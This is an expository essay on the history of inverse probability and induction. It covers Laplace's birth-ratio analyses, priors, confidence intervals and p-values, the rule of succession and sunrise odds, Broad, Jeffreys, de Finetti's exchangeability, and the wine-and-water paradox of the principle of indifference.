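In the *Philosophical Essay*, Laplace reported a different explanation. Parents in the country around Paris sent abandoned children to the city's foundling hospital, girls more often than boys. Without the foundlings, the ratio of boys to girls in Paris was about 22 to 21, close to the ratio elsewhere in France. Laplace had been right that chance alone did not explain the difference between the registers, but x measured the share of boys among the children on the Paris registers, not the chance that a Parisian mother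 would have a boy.

The difference between Naples and Paris is smaller, and Laplace put the odds that it was real at barely a hundred to one, despite having data on more than two million births. He pointed out that establishing a difference half as large takes about four times as many observations.

More girls than boys were born in Viteaux. With a uniform prior, Laplace found a probability of 0.67 that a girl was really the more likely birth there. He thought these odds of two to one were too weak to outweigh the analogy with all the towns where large numbers of births had shown the opposite. He was arguing from a prior, although he did not put it into the formula. If we do so by assuming that the chance of a boy in European towns follows a normal curve centered on 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the probability that girls were favored in Viteaux is 2.3% before we look at its births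 and only 3.1% afterward.

### Why the prior matters in Viteaux and not in Paris

The table applies four priors to both places. The second is proportional to (1−x)⁹, which gives odds of 1,023 to 1 that x is below 1/2. The third is the prior equivalent to 1,000 earlier births, and the fourth is the normal curve for towns.

| Prior | Paris: 95% range for x | Paris: probability that x ≤ 1/2 | Viteaux: probability that x ≤ 1/2 |
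|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5083 to 0.5111 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.67 |
| Proportional to (1−x)⁹ | 0.5083 to 0.5111 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.81 |
| Proportional to x⁵⁰⁰(1−x)⁵⁰⁰ | 0.5083 to 0.5111 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.59 |
| Normal curve for towns | 0.5083 to 0.5111 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.03 |

For the Paris data, the likelihood is negligible except within about 0.003 of 0.5097. Each of these priors is nearly constant over that interval, and a constant cancels out of the formula. The prior can still change the tiny probability that x is 1/2 or less, which is roughly proportional to the ratio of the prior's height just below 1/2 to its height near 0.51. That ratio would have to be about 10⁴⁰ to raise the probability to 1%. For the Viteaux data, the likelihood covers a range more than thirty times as wide, over which the priors vary a great deal.

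Laplace had already argued in 1781 that, with enough observations, the best estimate of x is nearly the same whatever the prior. The modern theorem says more. As the number of births grows, the posterior distribution of x approaches a normal curve centered on the observed share x̂, with standard deviation

s = √(x̂(1−x̂)/n).

For any c, the posterior probability that x lies between x̂ − cs and x̂ + cs therefore approaches the area under the standard normal curve between −c and c, which is 0.95 when c = 1.96. This requires the true chance to be strictly between 0 and 1, and the prior density to be continuous and positive there.

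Statisticians call this the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, traces the name to Jerzy Neyman and his student Lucien Le Cam in the 1950s. He notes that Neyman was evidently unaware, at least in the 1930s, that nineteenth-century authors had explained the result.

If people's priors break the theorem's conditions, they may still disagree however much data they have. If a person rules out values of x above 1/2 and spreads the prior evenly from 0 to 1/2, the Paris births will make him 95% sure that x lies between 0.4998 and 0.5. If he instead allows only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, he will become practically certain that x is exactly 0.5.

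A prior that puts a lump of probability on a single value also lies outside the theorem. Suppose such a prior gives probability 1/2 to x being exactly 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly from 0 to 1. Given the Paris births, the probability that x is exactly 1/2 is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which is about 19,000 times Laplace's figure but still negligible. With a count closer to even, the lump can determine the conclusion even in a sample of this size, as an example below shows.

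### Laplace's later argument without a prior

In 1810 Laplace proved what is now called the central limit theorem: under fairly mild conditions, the average of many independent quantities nearly follows a normal curve, whatever their individual distributions. According to Shafer, this made the inverse rule less interesting to Laplace. A normal curve based on a large sample is so narrow that the prior would have little effect. Laplace never disowned the rule, but in later applications he usually argued as Jacob Bernoulli had, from a fixed chance to the results it would probably produce.

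The *Analytic Theory* shows how this works for an unknown chance x. Laplace first supposes that x is known and finds how close to it the observed share will probably be. For 493,472 births, the share of boys has a probability of about 0.95 of falling within 0.0014 of x. Since the distance between the two is the same whichever one is unknown, he uses this result to give limits for x around the observed share. The width of the limits depends slightly on x, so he calculates it using the observed share instead.

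For Paris, the limits found without a prior are 0.5083 and 0.5111, the same as with the uniform prior. Laplace remarks that one can reach such results directly by treating the chance as a variable between zero and one and finding the probabilities of its values after the event. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, identifies the interval without a prior as what is now called a confidence interval.

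The mathematician Joseph Fourier, who worked for the statistics bureau of the Paris region, made the method easy to use. In his 1826 report, he gave limits of 1.96 standard deviations for a probability of 19/20, and treated it as certain that the true value lies within about 4.24 standard deviations. With these wider limits, the chance of a boy in Paris lies between 0.5067 and 0.5127, which still excludes 1/2.

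In a passage Shafer translates, Cournot argues that Bayes's rule gains an objective value in large samples because it gives the same answer as Bernoulli's theorem, which is true whatever the prior. Many authors thought the reverse, that Bernoulli's argument became exact by approaching Bayes's rule. Cournot's argument is a good reason to trust the Paris interval, but it doesn't support the uniform prior in Viteaux.

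Either method can give a wrong answer if the model is mistaken. Laplace combined the available measurements of Jupiter's mass and gave limits that he would have bet a million to one contained the true value. Five years after his death, the astronomer George Airy showed that the true value was well outside them. The figure of 10⁻⁴² for Paris likewise depends on the assumptions that the births were independent, that the chance of a boy stayed constant for 26 years, and that the clerks recorded boys and girls equally well. The probability that one of these assumptions is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴².

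### Can a constant have a probability?

In Laplace's model, the chance x of a male birth in Paris was a fixed number that nobody had drawn from a collection of possible values. If a probability is a frequency, it is hard to see what a probability of 0.95 that x lies between two limits could mean.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made this objection in an 1878 essay, "The Probability of Induction". He said we could speak of the probability of one arrangement of nature rather than another if universes were "as plenty as blackberries" and we could shake them up in a bag, draw a sample, and see what proportion had each arrangement, but we have only one universe. Venn, in *The Logic of Chance*, likewise says that probability belongs to a long series of events. In his view, an unknown cause has a probability only if it belongs to a series of similar causes.

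Fisher objected that a prior uniform in x is not uniform in x². He also argued in the early 1920s that the inverse problem has no definite answer unless we know the process that produces the different values of the unknown. He accepted the rule when such a process exists. In one of his examples, two black mice each carry a hidden gene for brown fur. By Mendel's laws, a black offspring has a 2/3 probability of carrying the gene, and a breeder can update this probability as the mouse has young of its own.

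Neyman took a stricter view in 1937. He argued that the unknown is a constant, so even after we see the data, the statement that it lies between 0.5083 and 0.5111 is either true or false. If we insist on giving the statement a probability, that probability is 1 or 0, and we do not know which.

The strength of this point depends on the case. Viteaux was one of thousands of towns, so a statistician could in principle find out how the chance of a boy varies among them and use that distribution as a prior with a frequency meaning. There is no comparable population from which to obtain a prior for Jupiter's mass.

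### What a test and a confidence interval assert

Critics of inverse probability needed another way to learn from data, and one was the significance test. It starts from a single hypothesis, here that x is exactly 1/2, and calculates how probable a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if that hypothesis were true. This probability is the p-value. For 251,527 or more boys out of 493,472 births, the p-value is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁴², or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴² if we also count excesses of girls at least as large. Both values are far below 5%, which Fisher's 1925 manual adopted as a convenient limit for calling a result significant.

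The one-sided p-value is only 2% larger than Laplace's posterior probability. They are close because of the relation used to check Price's lottery figures. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that x is 1/2 or less equals the probability, if x is 1/2, of more boys than were observed, plus half the probability of exactly the observed number, which the p-value includes in full. But the p-value is a direct probability, so it would stay the same if we used the normal curve for towns as the prior, while the posterior probability would fall to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴³.

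When one hypothesis has a very low prior, the probability of the data under the other hypothesis can differ greatly from that other hypothesis's posterior probability. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn with 1 white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who names the wrong color one time in twenty says it was white. If the ball was black, the probability of this report is 5%, which just meets Fisher's limit for rejecting "black". But the posterior probability that the ball was black is 98%.

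A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose limits enclose the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, or in approximately 95% if the procedure relies on the normal curve. For Paris, the usual procedure gives 0.5083 to 0.5111. The posterior probability that x lies in this interval, given these particular births, is also 95%, but Neyman's 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds.

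The methods also give different numbers in small samples. After ten births, all of them boys, the normal-curve formula gives a useless interval from 1 to 1. An exact version of Neyman's method gives 0.741 as a lower 95% limit for x. With a uniform prior, x has a 95% probability of being above 0.762.

Because a p-value depends on how often a procedure would mislead us, it also depends on what else the investigator tried. Cournot saw this in 1843, when statisticians were comparing the ratio of boys to girls in many different groups. They could divide births by season, by birth order, or by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion. With twenty independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level, and readers usually see only that one. Shafer finds the same problem in later British work. He suggests that it was hard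 to notice for people who thought of probability as a relation between a proposition and the evidence, since it seemed odd to them that the other comparisons should matter.

Under the general rule, an unsuccessful search through other groups does not change the likelihoods for the group that stood out. But an arbitrary grouping should have a low prior probability of showing a real difference. Cournot came close to this idea when he wrote that a reader who knows nothing of the search must judge the result partly by the intrinsic importance of the grouping, though he did not think this judgment could be expressed as a number.

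### The replies of Jeffreys and de Finetti

The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued with Fisher about inverse probability in the 1930s and set out his own system in *Theory of Probability* (1939). For Jeffreys, a probability is the degree of belief that is reasonable on given information. Saying that x probably lies between 0.5083 and 0.5111 describes how far the registers support different statements about a constant. It doesn't imply that x varies or came from a population. Jeffreys thought we need probabilities for constants because they are usually what we are uncertain about.

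He also criticized the p-value for including results more extreme than the one observed. He wrote that a true hypothesis may be rejected "because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". In his own tests, he compared the probability of the data under the hypothesis with their average probability under the alternatives. He often gave the hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2.

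Giving x = 1/2 its own prior probability can reverse the conclusion of a significance test. Suppose that Paris had recorded 247,425 boys among the same total number of births. The two-sided p-value for x = 1/2 is just under 5%, so the excess of boys is significant by Fisher's limit. But if we give x = 1/2 a prior probability of 1/2 and spread the rest evenly from 0 to 1, the posterior probability that x = 1/2 is 98.8%. The observed count is very improbable under most of the alternative values, which lowers their average likelihood.

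The result depends heavily on those alternatives. If we spread the other half of the prior only from 0.49 to 0.51, the probability that x is exactly 1/2 falls to 62%. So the prior can still determine the result of a test of one exact value, even though it hardly affects the estimate of x in a sample this large. Jeffreys's answer to Peirce shows that a probability for a constant can make sense, but we still have to choose and defend a prior.

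De Finetti, who based probabilities on bets, replied by doing without the unknown constant. Nobody can ever settle a bet on the exact value of x, but people can bet on births. Suppose that someone considers every order of the same numbers of boys and girls equally probable, so that boy-boy-girl has the same probability as girl-boy-boy. De Finetti's term for such a sequence is "exchangeable". He proved in the 1930s that if this holds for sequences of every length, the person's probability for any particular order of p boys and q girls must have the form

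∫₀¹ x^p(1−x)^q dF(x),

where F is a probability distribution on the values from 0 to 1. This is the denominator of the general form, with F as the prior.

A person who satisfies the condition will therefore bet exactly as if there were an unknown chance x with a prior F, even if he thinks no such chance exists. The prior sums up his opinions about births, which he can hold without supposing that there is a bag of universes. Bayes's scholium similarly replaced indifference about the hidden chance with indifference about the number of successes.

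The condition about every length is necessary. Suppose a room holds one boy and one girl, and they come out one at a time. Boy-girl and girl-boy are equally probable, and we are certain that the two children will differ, but no prior over x gives this outcome probability 1. For any fixed x, the probability of one boy and one girl is 2x(1−x), which is at most 1/2, so its average over any prior is also at most 1/2. The theorem does not apply because we cannot extend the sequence beyond two children.

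De Finetti's theorem allows F to be any probability distribution, so two people can both assume that all orders are equally probable and still disagree about Viteaux. The assumption is also a substantial one. Someone who holds it without reservation will draw the same conclusion from the Paris totals whether the boys were spread evenly over the 26 years or became steadily rarer, because only the totals enter the formula. To allow for a change such as a growing number of foundling girls, he would have to give up the assumption.

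## Will the sun rise tomorrow? Predicting the next case

From the Paris registers, Laplace found the probability that the chance of a boy, x, lay within certain limits. An expectant parent would rather know the probability that the next child will be a boy. If x were known, the answer would simply be x. Since it isn't, we have to average over its possible values, as Laplace did for the third draw from the two-ball urn. With an integral in place of the sum, his seventh principle gives the predictive probability

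P(success next | E) = ∫₀¹ x f(x|E) dx,

where f(x|E) is the posterior density of x.

### The rule of succession

Suppose that n trials have given s successes, and that the prior is uniform. The posterior density is then x^s(1−x)^(n−s) divided by the area under that curve, which is s!(n−s)!/(n+1)!. Multiplying the curve by x raises the first exponent by one, so the new area is (s+1)!(n−s)!/(n+2)!. Dividing the second area by the first gives

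P(success next | s successes in n trials) = (s+1)/(n+2).

This is the rule of succession, which Laplace first published in 1774. Zabell points out in *The Rule of Succession* (1989) that the name comes from Venn, one of the rule's fiercest critics.

Bayes's table gives a proof without calculus, the kind that Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* recommends as simpler. After n throws, the n + 1 balls divide the table's width into n + 2 gaps. The next ball is equally likely to land in any gap, because every left-to-right order of the balls is equally probable. If s balls lie on the success side of the line, that side contains s + 1 of the gaps, so the next throw succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2).

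Before any trials, the rule gives 1/2. After one success in one trial it gives 2/3, and after ten successes in ten trials, 11/12. The result is closer to 1/2 than the observed share of successes, but the difference becomes negligible in a large sample. For Paris, the probability that the next child is a boy differs from the recorded share of boys by less than one ten-millionth.

The derivation assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial, that the trials are independent once that chance is given, and that all values of the chance were equally probable beforehand. In his scholium, Bayes tried to justify the last assumption for any event we know nothing about. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, describes a case that meets all three assumptions. An urn holds a vast number of bent coins, whose chances of landing heads are spread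 evenly from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. If the first ten tosses are all heads, the probability of another head is 11/12, which one could check by repeating the whole procedure many times.

### The sunrise figures of Price, Laplace and Buffon

In 1739 Hume wrote that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise only probable would appear ridiculous. Price took up the example in his appendix to Bayes's essay. He imagined a person newly brought into the world who sees the sun set and has no idea whether it will come back. The sun's first appearance shows only that such a thing can happen, so Price started counting with the first return.

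After p successes and no failures, the posterior probability that the chance of success is above 1/2 is 1 − (1/2)^(p+1). The odds are therefore 2^(p+1) − 1 to 1 that another return is more likely than not. For a million returns, Price gave odds of 2^1,000,000 to 1, about half what his own formula gives.

Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. These odds follow from the rule of succession, which gives a probability of (s+1)/(s+2), or odds of s + 1 to 1, after the sun has risen on all s days observed.

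| Successes without a failure | Odds that the chance is above 1/2 (Price) | Odds on the next success (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 2,047 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,001 − 1 to 1 | 1,000,001 to 1 |

Price's odds are much longer because his statement would be true even if the chance were only 0.51. He understood this, and he also worked out how large the chance itself probably was. After a million returns, he gave a probability of 0.5352 that the true odds on another return were no more than 1,600,000 to 1, and 0.5105 that they were no less than 1,400,000 to 1. The true odds are equally likely to be above or below about 1,443,000 to 1, which is not far from the last figure in the table.

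The French naturalist Buffon confused the two questions. In 1777, taking the world to be 6,000 years old, he put the odds on the next sunrise at 2^2,189,999 to 1, a number with more than 659,000 digits. Zabell found that Buffon had copied Price's story of the newcomer almost word for word without credit. Buffon evidently copied Price's odds too, and treated them as odds on the sunrise itself. Laplace rejected the figure, saying that Buffon did not know how to reason correctly from past events to future ones. For Buffon's 6,000 years, the rule of succession gives about 2.19 million to 1.

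Neither Price nor Laplace thought that these were the right odds for an educated adult. Price warned that his results "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". A person who has already found nature regular in other ways can learn much more from a few repetitions. Laplace added, right after giving his figure, that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now stop it. The standard English translation says that this person recognizes "the principal regulator" of days and seasons, which sounds like a deity, but Zabell points out that the French means a regulating principle.

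Price also concluded, against Hume, that uniform experience never amounts to proof, because however often the sun has risen, there is still some probability that it will fail to rise.

### Objections to the rule

Venn thought that repetition alone did not justify a prediction. In early editions of *The Logic of Chance* he gave examples in which past successes make another success less likely. Drawing cards from a pack without putting them back is a simple case. After three aces in three draws, the rule of succession gives a probability of 4/5 for a fourth ace, while the correct figure is 1/49. The rule fails here because each draw changes the chance of an ace. Venn held that we must first establish by induction that a series is stable, for instance that four men in ten live to be 56, before we can use probability to work out what follows.

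The French philosopher Condorcet claimed in 1785 that we expect the sun to rise for the same kind of reason that we expect not to draw the one black ball among ten million white ones. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand replied that the probability of drawing the black ball is a fixed number, and anyone who gives another is mistaken, whereas the probability of the sunrise varies from one person to another. Like Venn, Bertrand questioned whether nature resembles an urn of balls.

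The economist John Maynard Keynes attacked the uniform prior in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Jevons had argued that the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive" has probability 1/2 for us because we do not know what "platythliptic" means. Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic then has probability 1/2 for people who know no Arabic. Similarly, for someone who has never seen a sunrise, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2 that the sun will rise. Keynes also objected to assigning probabilities to unknown probabilities, and so to putting any prior on x.

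Norton mainly objects to the assumption that sunrises are independent. The same rotation of the earth produces every sunrise, so if a collision with a stray body in space stopped one, it would stop the following ones too. A better estimate of the risk would start with how many such bodies there are.

Norton also applies the rule to waking up in the morning. According to American mortality tables, a man of 20 has a probability of about 0.9999968 of waking tomorrow, and a woman of 100 about 0.99902. The rule of succession gives the woman the higher probability, because she has woken roughly 36,500 times and he has woken about 7,300 times. It overstates his risk of dying by a factor of about 43 and understates hers by a factor of about 36. Other knowledge therefore lowers the probability in her case, although De Morgan had described the rule's probabilities as minima that other knowledge could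 increase.

Norton goes further and argues that without background facts we are not entitled to assign any probability. He thinks even 1/2 is not neutral, because it implies that in similar situations the event would happen about half the time. The mortality tables show that a model based on relevant facts is better than the rule, but that model also uses probabilities, so the tables do not establish Norton's stronger claim.

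### Why general laws do badly

Scientists often want to know about more than the next case. If an ornithologist has seen 99 crows and all were black, how probable is it that all crows are black? The English philosopher C. D. Broad took up this question in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* (1918). He considers a bag of N counters in which every number of white counters from 0 to N is equally probable before any are drawn. A person then draws n counters without putting any back, and all n are white.

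The prior probability that all N counters are white is 1/(N+1). The probability that the first n are all white is 1/(n+1), because on this prior every number of whites in the first n draws is also equally probable. If all N counters are white, the first n must be, so dividing the one probability by the other gives

P(all N white | first n white) = (n+1)/(N+1).

The same formula gives the probability that the next counter is white. If the first n are white, the next one is white exactly when the first n + 1 all are, so setting N = n + 1 gives (n+1)/(n+2). This is Laplace's rule, and it does not depend on the size of the bag.

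In a paper of 1799, Prevost and Lhuilier reached the same result for the next draw from a bag of unknown contents, and Todhunter found its agreement with Laplace's rule remarkable. Zabell explains the agreement by showing that any given sequence of results has the same probability with the bag as with Bayes's table, because both make every number of successes equally probable and every order of the same successes and failures equally probable. The agreement weakens one of Keynes's objections, since we can derive the rule from the bag without mentioning an unknown chance.

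Suppose there are a million crows and the ornithologist has seen 99, all of them black. The probability that the next crow will be black is then 99%, but the probability that all crows are black is only 100/1,000,001, or about one in ten thousand. This second probability approaches zero as the population size N grows, and in an infinite population it is zero however many crows she has seen.

De Morgan had already accepted this consequence. He wrote in 1847 that if 100 cases have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing too. In his view, no finite experience can make it probable that the future will match the past forever. Under the rule, Laplace's own data give a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

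Broad thought that the rule suited nature less well than draws from a bag. An ornithologist might count the same crow twice, and crows might change color. More seriously, she cannot see crows that have not yet hatched, and she sees only those in certain places, as if the bag were too deep for her arm and had a partition inside. People who had seen only white swans were wrong to conclude that all swans were white, because Australia has black ones.

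If only 500 of 1,000 counters are within reach, and 99 drawn from those are all white, the probability that all 500 are white is 100/501. If the draws give no information about the other 500, the probability that those are all white is 1/501. The probability of the law that all 1,000 are white is then about 0.0004, compared with about 0.1 if every counter had been within reach. Broad's conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the two halves of the bag are unrelated. An ornithologist who knows that crows share ancestors has a reason to reject that assumption for crows.

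According to Broad, the laws of probability cannot justify our confidence in laws of nature without some further premise about the world. In the second part of *The Relation between Induction and Probability* (1920), he wrote that without such a premise induction would be "a guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck".

### Giving the law its own prior

The calculation makes laws improbable because it gives them very low prior probabilities. "All crows are black" corresponds to one of 1,000,001 possible totals, each with the same prior, so its prior is less than one in a million. In their 1919 reply to Broad, *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch argue that equal priors are rarely justified in such cases. Similar things tend to occur together, so a bag is more likely to be all one color, or to lack that color entirely,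 than equal priors imply.

They also showed that a large sample usually reveals the approximate composition of the whole population, however big it is, unless the prior is very unusual. With a uniform prior, 99 black crows make it 99.4% probable that more than 95% of all crows are black. They thought people inferred no more than this about crows, since everyone knows that albinos occur. They agreed with Broad that experience alone was not enough to establish a law without exceptions, which needed "some further datum". That datum might be the certainty that one of two competing laws was true. A single observation that contradicted one would then prove the other.

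In 1921 they proposed giving the law a prior probability of its own, according to Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*. Let r be the prior probability that every case is a success, and spread the remaining 1 − r evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. The law gives n successes in a row a probability of 1, while the uniform alternative gives them 1/(n+1). In the odds form, the posterior odds on the law are therefore

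[r/(1−r)] × (n+1).

If r is 1/10, the prior odds are 1 to 9. After 99 successes they become 100 to 9, so the law has a probability of 100/109, or about 0.92. The size of the population no longer matters.

| Successes without a failure | Law, equal priors in a population of a million | Law, prior of 1/1,000 | Law, prior of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
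| 999 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The prediction for the next case also improves. With a prior of 1/10 on the law, the probability that the hundredth case will be an exception is 9/109 × 1/101, or about 1 in 1,200, compared with 1 in 101 under Laplace's rule. In 1932 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that if the law has a prior of 1/2, the probability that the next case will be an exception after n successes is 1/(n+2)². The difference is larger for longer predictions. After ten successes, the probability that the next eleven cases will all succeed is 1/2 under Laplace's rule and 23/24 with a prior of 1/2 on the law.

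*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) records that Jeffreys later called his papers with Wrinch "the basis of all my later work on scientific inference". The tests in his *Theory of Probability* use the same idea, giving an exact value such as x = 1/2 its own prior.

An obvious objection is that the method assumes what we wanted to prove. The 99 cases give us no reason to start with 1/10, and a person who starts with 1/1,000 needs 11,099 successes to reach the same 0.92. Zabell answers that a prior of zero is not neutral either, since it amounts to certainty that the law is false. Anyone who is not certain of that must find the law more probable with each success. This is a good reason to choose a prior above zero, but it does not determine how large the prior should be.

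The result also depends on the alternatives to the law. A uniform prior gives a lot of weight to low chances of success, which 99 successes easily rule out. If the alternative prior is instead proportional to x⁹⁸, the average chance of success is 0.99. By a formula that Wagenmakers and colleagues give for such priors, the 99 successes then only double the odds on the law, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and its probability is 0.18 instead of 0.92. A long run of successes is therefore much better evidence that exceptions are rare than that there are none. Broad (1944) makes a similar point about drawing counters from a bag. After a long run of white counters, the bag probably contains only white ones or almost only white ones, and in both cases the next is very likely to be white.

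Rival laws are a more serious difficulty. "All crows are black" and "all crows are black until 2100 and white afterward" give the same probability to everything anyone has seen. Observations before 2100 cannot change the ratio of their probabilities, so if the two laws began equally probable, they will stay so until then. Broad had noted in 1918 that we can invent any number of laws that agree up to a given moment and then diverge. Infinitely many rivals cannot all have the same prior above zero, because the total would exceed 1. Whoever uses the remedy must therefore give the ordinary law a higher prior than most of its rivals, and the rule of inverse probability gives no reason to do so.

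### More than two kinds of outcome

Many trials have more than two possible results. If there are k kinds, and every combination of k chances that add up to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the probability that the next case will be of a kind seen s times in n trials is

(s+1)/(n+k).

Laplace had the mathematics for this, and De Morgan discussed it. With k = 2 categories, it is the ordinary rule of succession, but the answer depends on k. If somebody draws three red balls in a row and sorts colors into red and not red, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/5. If he distinguishes red, blue and green, it is 4/6.

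W. E. Johnson, a Cambridge logician, derived the formula in 1924 from two assumptions about observable results. He assumed that every order of the same results is equally probable, and that every set of totals is too. With three colors and two draws, for example, "two red" and "one red, one blue" would have the same probability. Johnson came to doubt the second assumption and replaced it with a weaker one in a paper published in 1932. He now required only that the probability of a given kind depend on s and n, and not on how the other n − s results are divided among the other kinds. This leads to a family of rules, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied in the 1950s under the name "continuum of inductive methods":

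(s + λ/k)/(n + λ).

Johnson's assumption works only with three or more kinds. With two kinds, s and n already determine how many results were of the other kind, so the assumption excludes nothing.

The number λ, which must be positive, measures how slowly a person learns. The formula is a weighted average of the observed share s/n, with weight n, and the initial probability 1/k, with weight λ. A person with λ = 30 treats the initial probability as if it were based on 30 earlier observations. The table gives the probability that the next ball will be red when there are three colors.

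| λ | After 8 red in 10 | After 800 red in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 (the rule with s + 1) | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Without limit | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The formula gives absurd predictions at both extremes of λ. If λ is nearly zero, drawing one red ball makes us almost certain that the next will be red. If λ is infinite, no amount of evidence changes the prediction. Johnson's assumptions do not determine which value to use between these extremes, so λ is another prior that we have to choose.

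The formula also ignores similarities between kinds. If the colors are light blue, dark blue and red, someone who draws a light blue ball might reasonably think dark blue more likely than red on the next draw, but under Johnson's assumption the two probabilities must remain equal. The formula cannot support general laws either, because for any fixed λ above zero, it gives probability zero to an endless series of results all of one kind.

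### Exchangeability and the problem of induction

Johnson's assumption about orders is the one that de Finetti later called exchangeability. De Finetti saw that it leads to a rule of succession without any further assumption about priors. Let w(r) be a person's probability, before any trials, for exactly r successes in n + 1 trials. After s successes and f failures in n trials, the odds on a success next are

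[(s+1)/(f+1)] × [w(s+1)/w(s)].

A success on the next trial would complete one particular order with s + 1 successes, and a failure would complete one with s successes. All orders with the same number of successes are equally probable, so the probability of each order is the probability of that number of successes divided by the number of orders that have it. There are (s+1)/(f+1) times as many orders with s successes as with s + 1, which gives the first factor.

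If all totals are equally probable, the second factor is 1 and the odds are s + 1 to f + 1, which is Laplace's rule. For the pack of cards, drawing four aces in four draws is 1/192 as probable as drawing three, so after three aces the odds on a fourth are 4 × 1/192, or 1 to 48. The formula therefore also covers cases like Venn's, where successes make another success less likely.

Any exchangeable sequence of N trials also behaves like draws from a bag with unknown contents. If we know that exactly k trials will be successes, and every order is equally probable, the trials are just like drawing all the counters, without replacement, from a bag of N counters, k of them white. A person's probabilities for the possible values of k act as priors for the contents of the bag. De Finetti can therefore say that nature resembles an urn for anyone who considers the order of the results irrelevant.

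The theorem about unknown chances, which applied to births in Paris, follows when the sequence could continue forever, because the imaginary bag can then be as large as we like. Taking a few counters from a very large bag hardly changes its contents, so the draws become independent, with a fixed chance equal to the share of white counters. By the theorem, this chance is the limit that the share of successes approaches, with probability 1, as the trials continue. The prior F in de Finetti's integral is the person's probability distribution for this limit.

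De Finetti thought that this helped with the problem of induction, which Hume posed in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that we cannot justify predictions from past experience without already assuming that the future will resemble the past. De Finetti's theorem shows that someone who considers a long series exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect successes at close to the observed rate after many trials, provided that his prior did not exclude rates near it. Different priors will then lead to similar but not identical predictions, as with the Paris births. Zabell calls this a profound achievement and one of the few occasions when a deep philosophical problem has yielded to direct attack.

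The theorem gives no reason to judge a series exchangeable. Someone who does so already treats tomorrow's trial like yesterday's, which Hume's skeptic refuses to do. The skeptic can expect the pattern to change tomorrow without violating any rule of probability. Even someone who judges a series exchangeable may learn nothing from it. A person who is certain that a coin is fair, for example, will still give heads a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row.

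Most people do not regard sunrises as exchangeable. Zabell compares two sequences that each contain one sunrise and one failure. The sun is very unlikely to rise tomorrow and fail to rise the day after, but it is far less likely to fail tomorrow and rise the day after, because whatever could stop it from rising once would probably stop it for good.

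## Wine and water: equal priors that depend on the description

Laplace's odds on the next sunrise depended on a uniform prior, which he chose because he knew nothing about the chance. The general form requires a prior for every hypothesis, so anyone without a die or a set of records to supply one is in the same position. Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that dice pose no such difficulty. Their makers cut them as perfect cubes and players roll them vigorously, so each face has the same probability.

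In other cases, priors traditionally come from the principle of indifference. Keynes, who named it, wrote in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that if we know of no reason to favor one of several alternatives over another, they are equally probable relative to what we know. A short history, *The Principle of Indifference*, finds the idea in Jacob Bernoulli's 1713 book, in a remark about balls in an urn. Laplace relied on it without naming it, and in 1886 the German physiologist Johannes von Kries called it the principle of insufficient reason.

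Laplace called cases equally possible when we are "equally undecided about" them, in the translation quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Giffin (2008), in *Maximum Entropy*, complains that Laplace never explained whether this requires a symmetry, as in a fair die, or only ignorance. Unlike a die, which has six faces however we describe it, an unknown quantity has no natural division into cases, and we can measure it in many ways.

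Shackel's *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* nevertheless calls the principle a necessary truth. Keynes agreed that it would be plausible if every probability had to be greater than, equal to or less than every other, because two probabilities would then have to be equal if there were no grounds for calling them unequal. But he thought some probabilities could not be compared.

### Three answers for one mixture

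A glass contains wine and water. We know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that the ratio is at most 2?

If we have no reason to favor any part of the range, the principle suggests a uniform prior for the ratio. The interval from 1/3 to 2 is 5/3 long and the whole range is 8/3 long, so the answer is 5/8. But we could just as well describe the mixture by the ratio of water to wine, or by the fraction of the liquid that is wine.

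| Quantity with a uniform prior | Its range | When wine to water is at most 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine to water | 1/3 to 3 | at most 2 | 5/8 |
| Water to wine | 1/3 to 3 | at least 1/2 | 15/16 |
| Fraction of wine | 1/4 to 3/4 | at most 2/3 | 5/6 |

The three calculations concern the same event and use the same information, but they give different probabilities because equal steps on one scale are unequal on another. Mixtures with more water than wine take up a quarter of the first scale, three quarters of the second, and half of the third.

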